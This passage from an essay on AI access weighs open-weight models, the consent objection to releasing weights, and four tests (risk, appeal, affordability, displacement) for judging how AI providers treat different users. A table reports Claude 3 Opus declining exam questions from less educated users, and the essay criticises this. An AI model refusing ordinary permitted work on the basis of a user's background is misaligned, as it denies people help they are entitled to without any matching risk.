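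Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model in this way. Its users can keep working if a company changes its rules, raises its prices or falls out with a government. They can also threaten more credibly to take their business elsewhere, which may make the company treat them better. There is some evidence that openness widens participation. Özcan and colleagues cite a report by the software site GitHub of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. Contributions from Asia, Africa and Latin America rose sharply, and GitHub linked this indirectly to open AI tools.

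Many people can't run the largest downloadable models themselves. Cisco Talos warns that most security teams lack the money, hardware and specialists to do so. They can rent a model from a hosting company, but that company then also controls their access, although it is usually easier to replace. Talos also suggests that companies in the same industry could jointly pay for a model and set its rules themselves. Carter and Butchello argue that a well-designed API may give people with little technical skill more real access than a file they can't run.

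Users of open-weight models also depend on whoever trains the next model. Zixuan Li, a director at the Chinese developer Z.ai, said in late 2025 that openness was necessary "right now" for people to use its models, according to Lawfare. Z.ai could stop releasing weights once it has enough customers. DeepSeek has already adopted a procedure for withholding weights.

The moral objection is that the people harmed by misuse never agreed to the risk. Developers gain customers and users gain freedom, but a woman whose photograph someone turns into pornography with a downloaded model may gain nothing. She had no say in the model's release, and no one can recall the copies already downloaded.

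Consent from every affected person can't be the standard, since that would also rule out hosted models, cars and most other technology. The patients of a badly defended hospital also didn't agree to go without tools that could have protected it. But people accept the risks of cars partly because they share the benefits, drivers must carry insurance, and manufacturers can recall faulty vehicles. People often share the benefits of open weights too, but they are rarely compensated for harm, and developers can't recall the weights after release.

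The objection is therefore strong for an image model that many people use to abuse women and children, but weak for a modest language model that adds little to what criminals can already do. For very capable models, it is also a reason not to leave the decision to the developer alone. Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, but somebody has to judge whether safety has been demonstrated. A public body that hears from likely victims as well as users would have a better claim to make that judgment than a company that profits from the release.

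### Four tests for a difference in treatment

A reader can judge most differences in treatment by asking whether they match differences in risk, whether people can appeal, whether honest users can afford to comply, and whether the restriction prevents more harm than it causes.

For the first test, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) offers five useful criteria for judging a request: how much it would contribute to an attack, how much risk the attack carries, how technically complex the task is, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. Nationality, education and the ability to pay aren't among them. Identity can still matter, but mainly as evidence that the person has permission and will be held accountable for misuse.

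An appeal should go to someone who did not make the original decision, and it should be decided quickly enough to help. A two-day wait may be fine for a researcher but too long for a company under attack. Complying involves waiting, paperwork and lost privacy as well as fees, so it makes sense to check whether the smallest honest user, such as a volunteer who maintains software in the evenings, could manage it.

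| Difference | Does it follow the risk? | Can people appeal? | Can honest users afford it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only verified organisations can use Claude to write exploits | Mostly | They can reapply | Often not, if they work alone |
| The June 2026 order against foreign nationals | No | Users had no evident route | No amount of money or paperwork helped |
| Claude 3 Opus declining exam questions from less educated users | No | No | They would have had to hide who they were |
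| Zero data retention for some businesses but not consumers | Partly | Consumers usually can't apply | Mainly larger customers |

The last test needs an estimate of displacement. Suppose misuse on one route would cause $2 million of harm a year, and a safeguard would interrupt 50,000 honest sessions at a cost of $10 each, or $500,000 in total. Based on the earlier estimates for professional criminals writing exploits, the safeguard would prevent about 66% of the harm, or $1.3 million, until open models catch up, which is well above its cost. After that, it would prevent only 8%, or $160,000, which is less than its cost.

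A safeguard that passes can still spread its cost unfairly. If the whole $500,000 fell on 50 small security firms, each would lose $10,000 a year to protect everyone else. The provider could remove much of that burden by verifying the firms quickly and for free.
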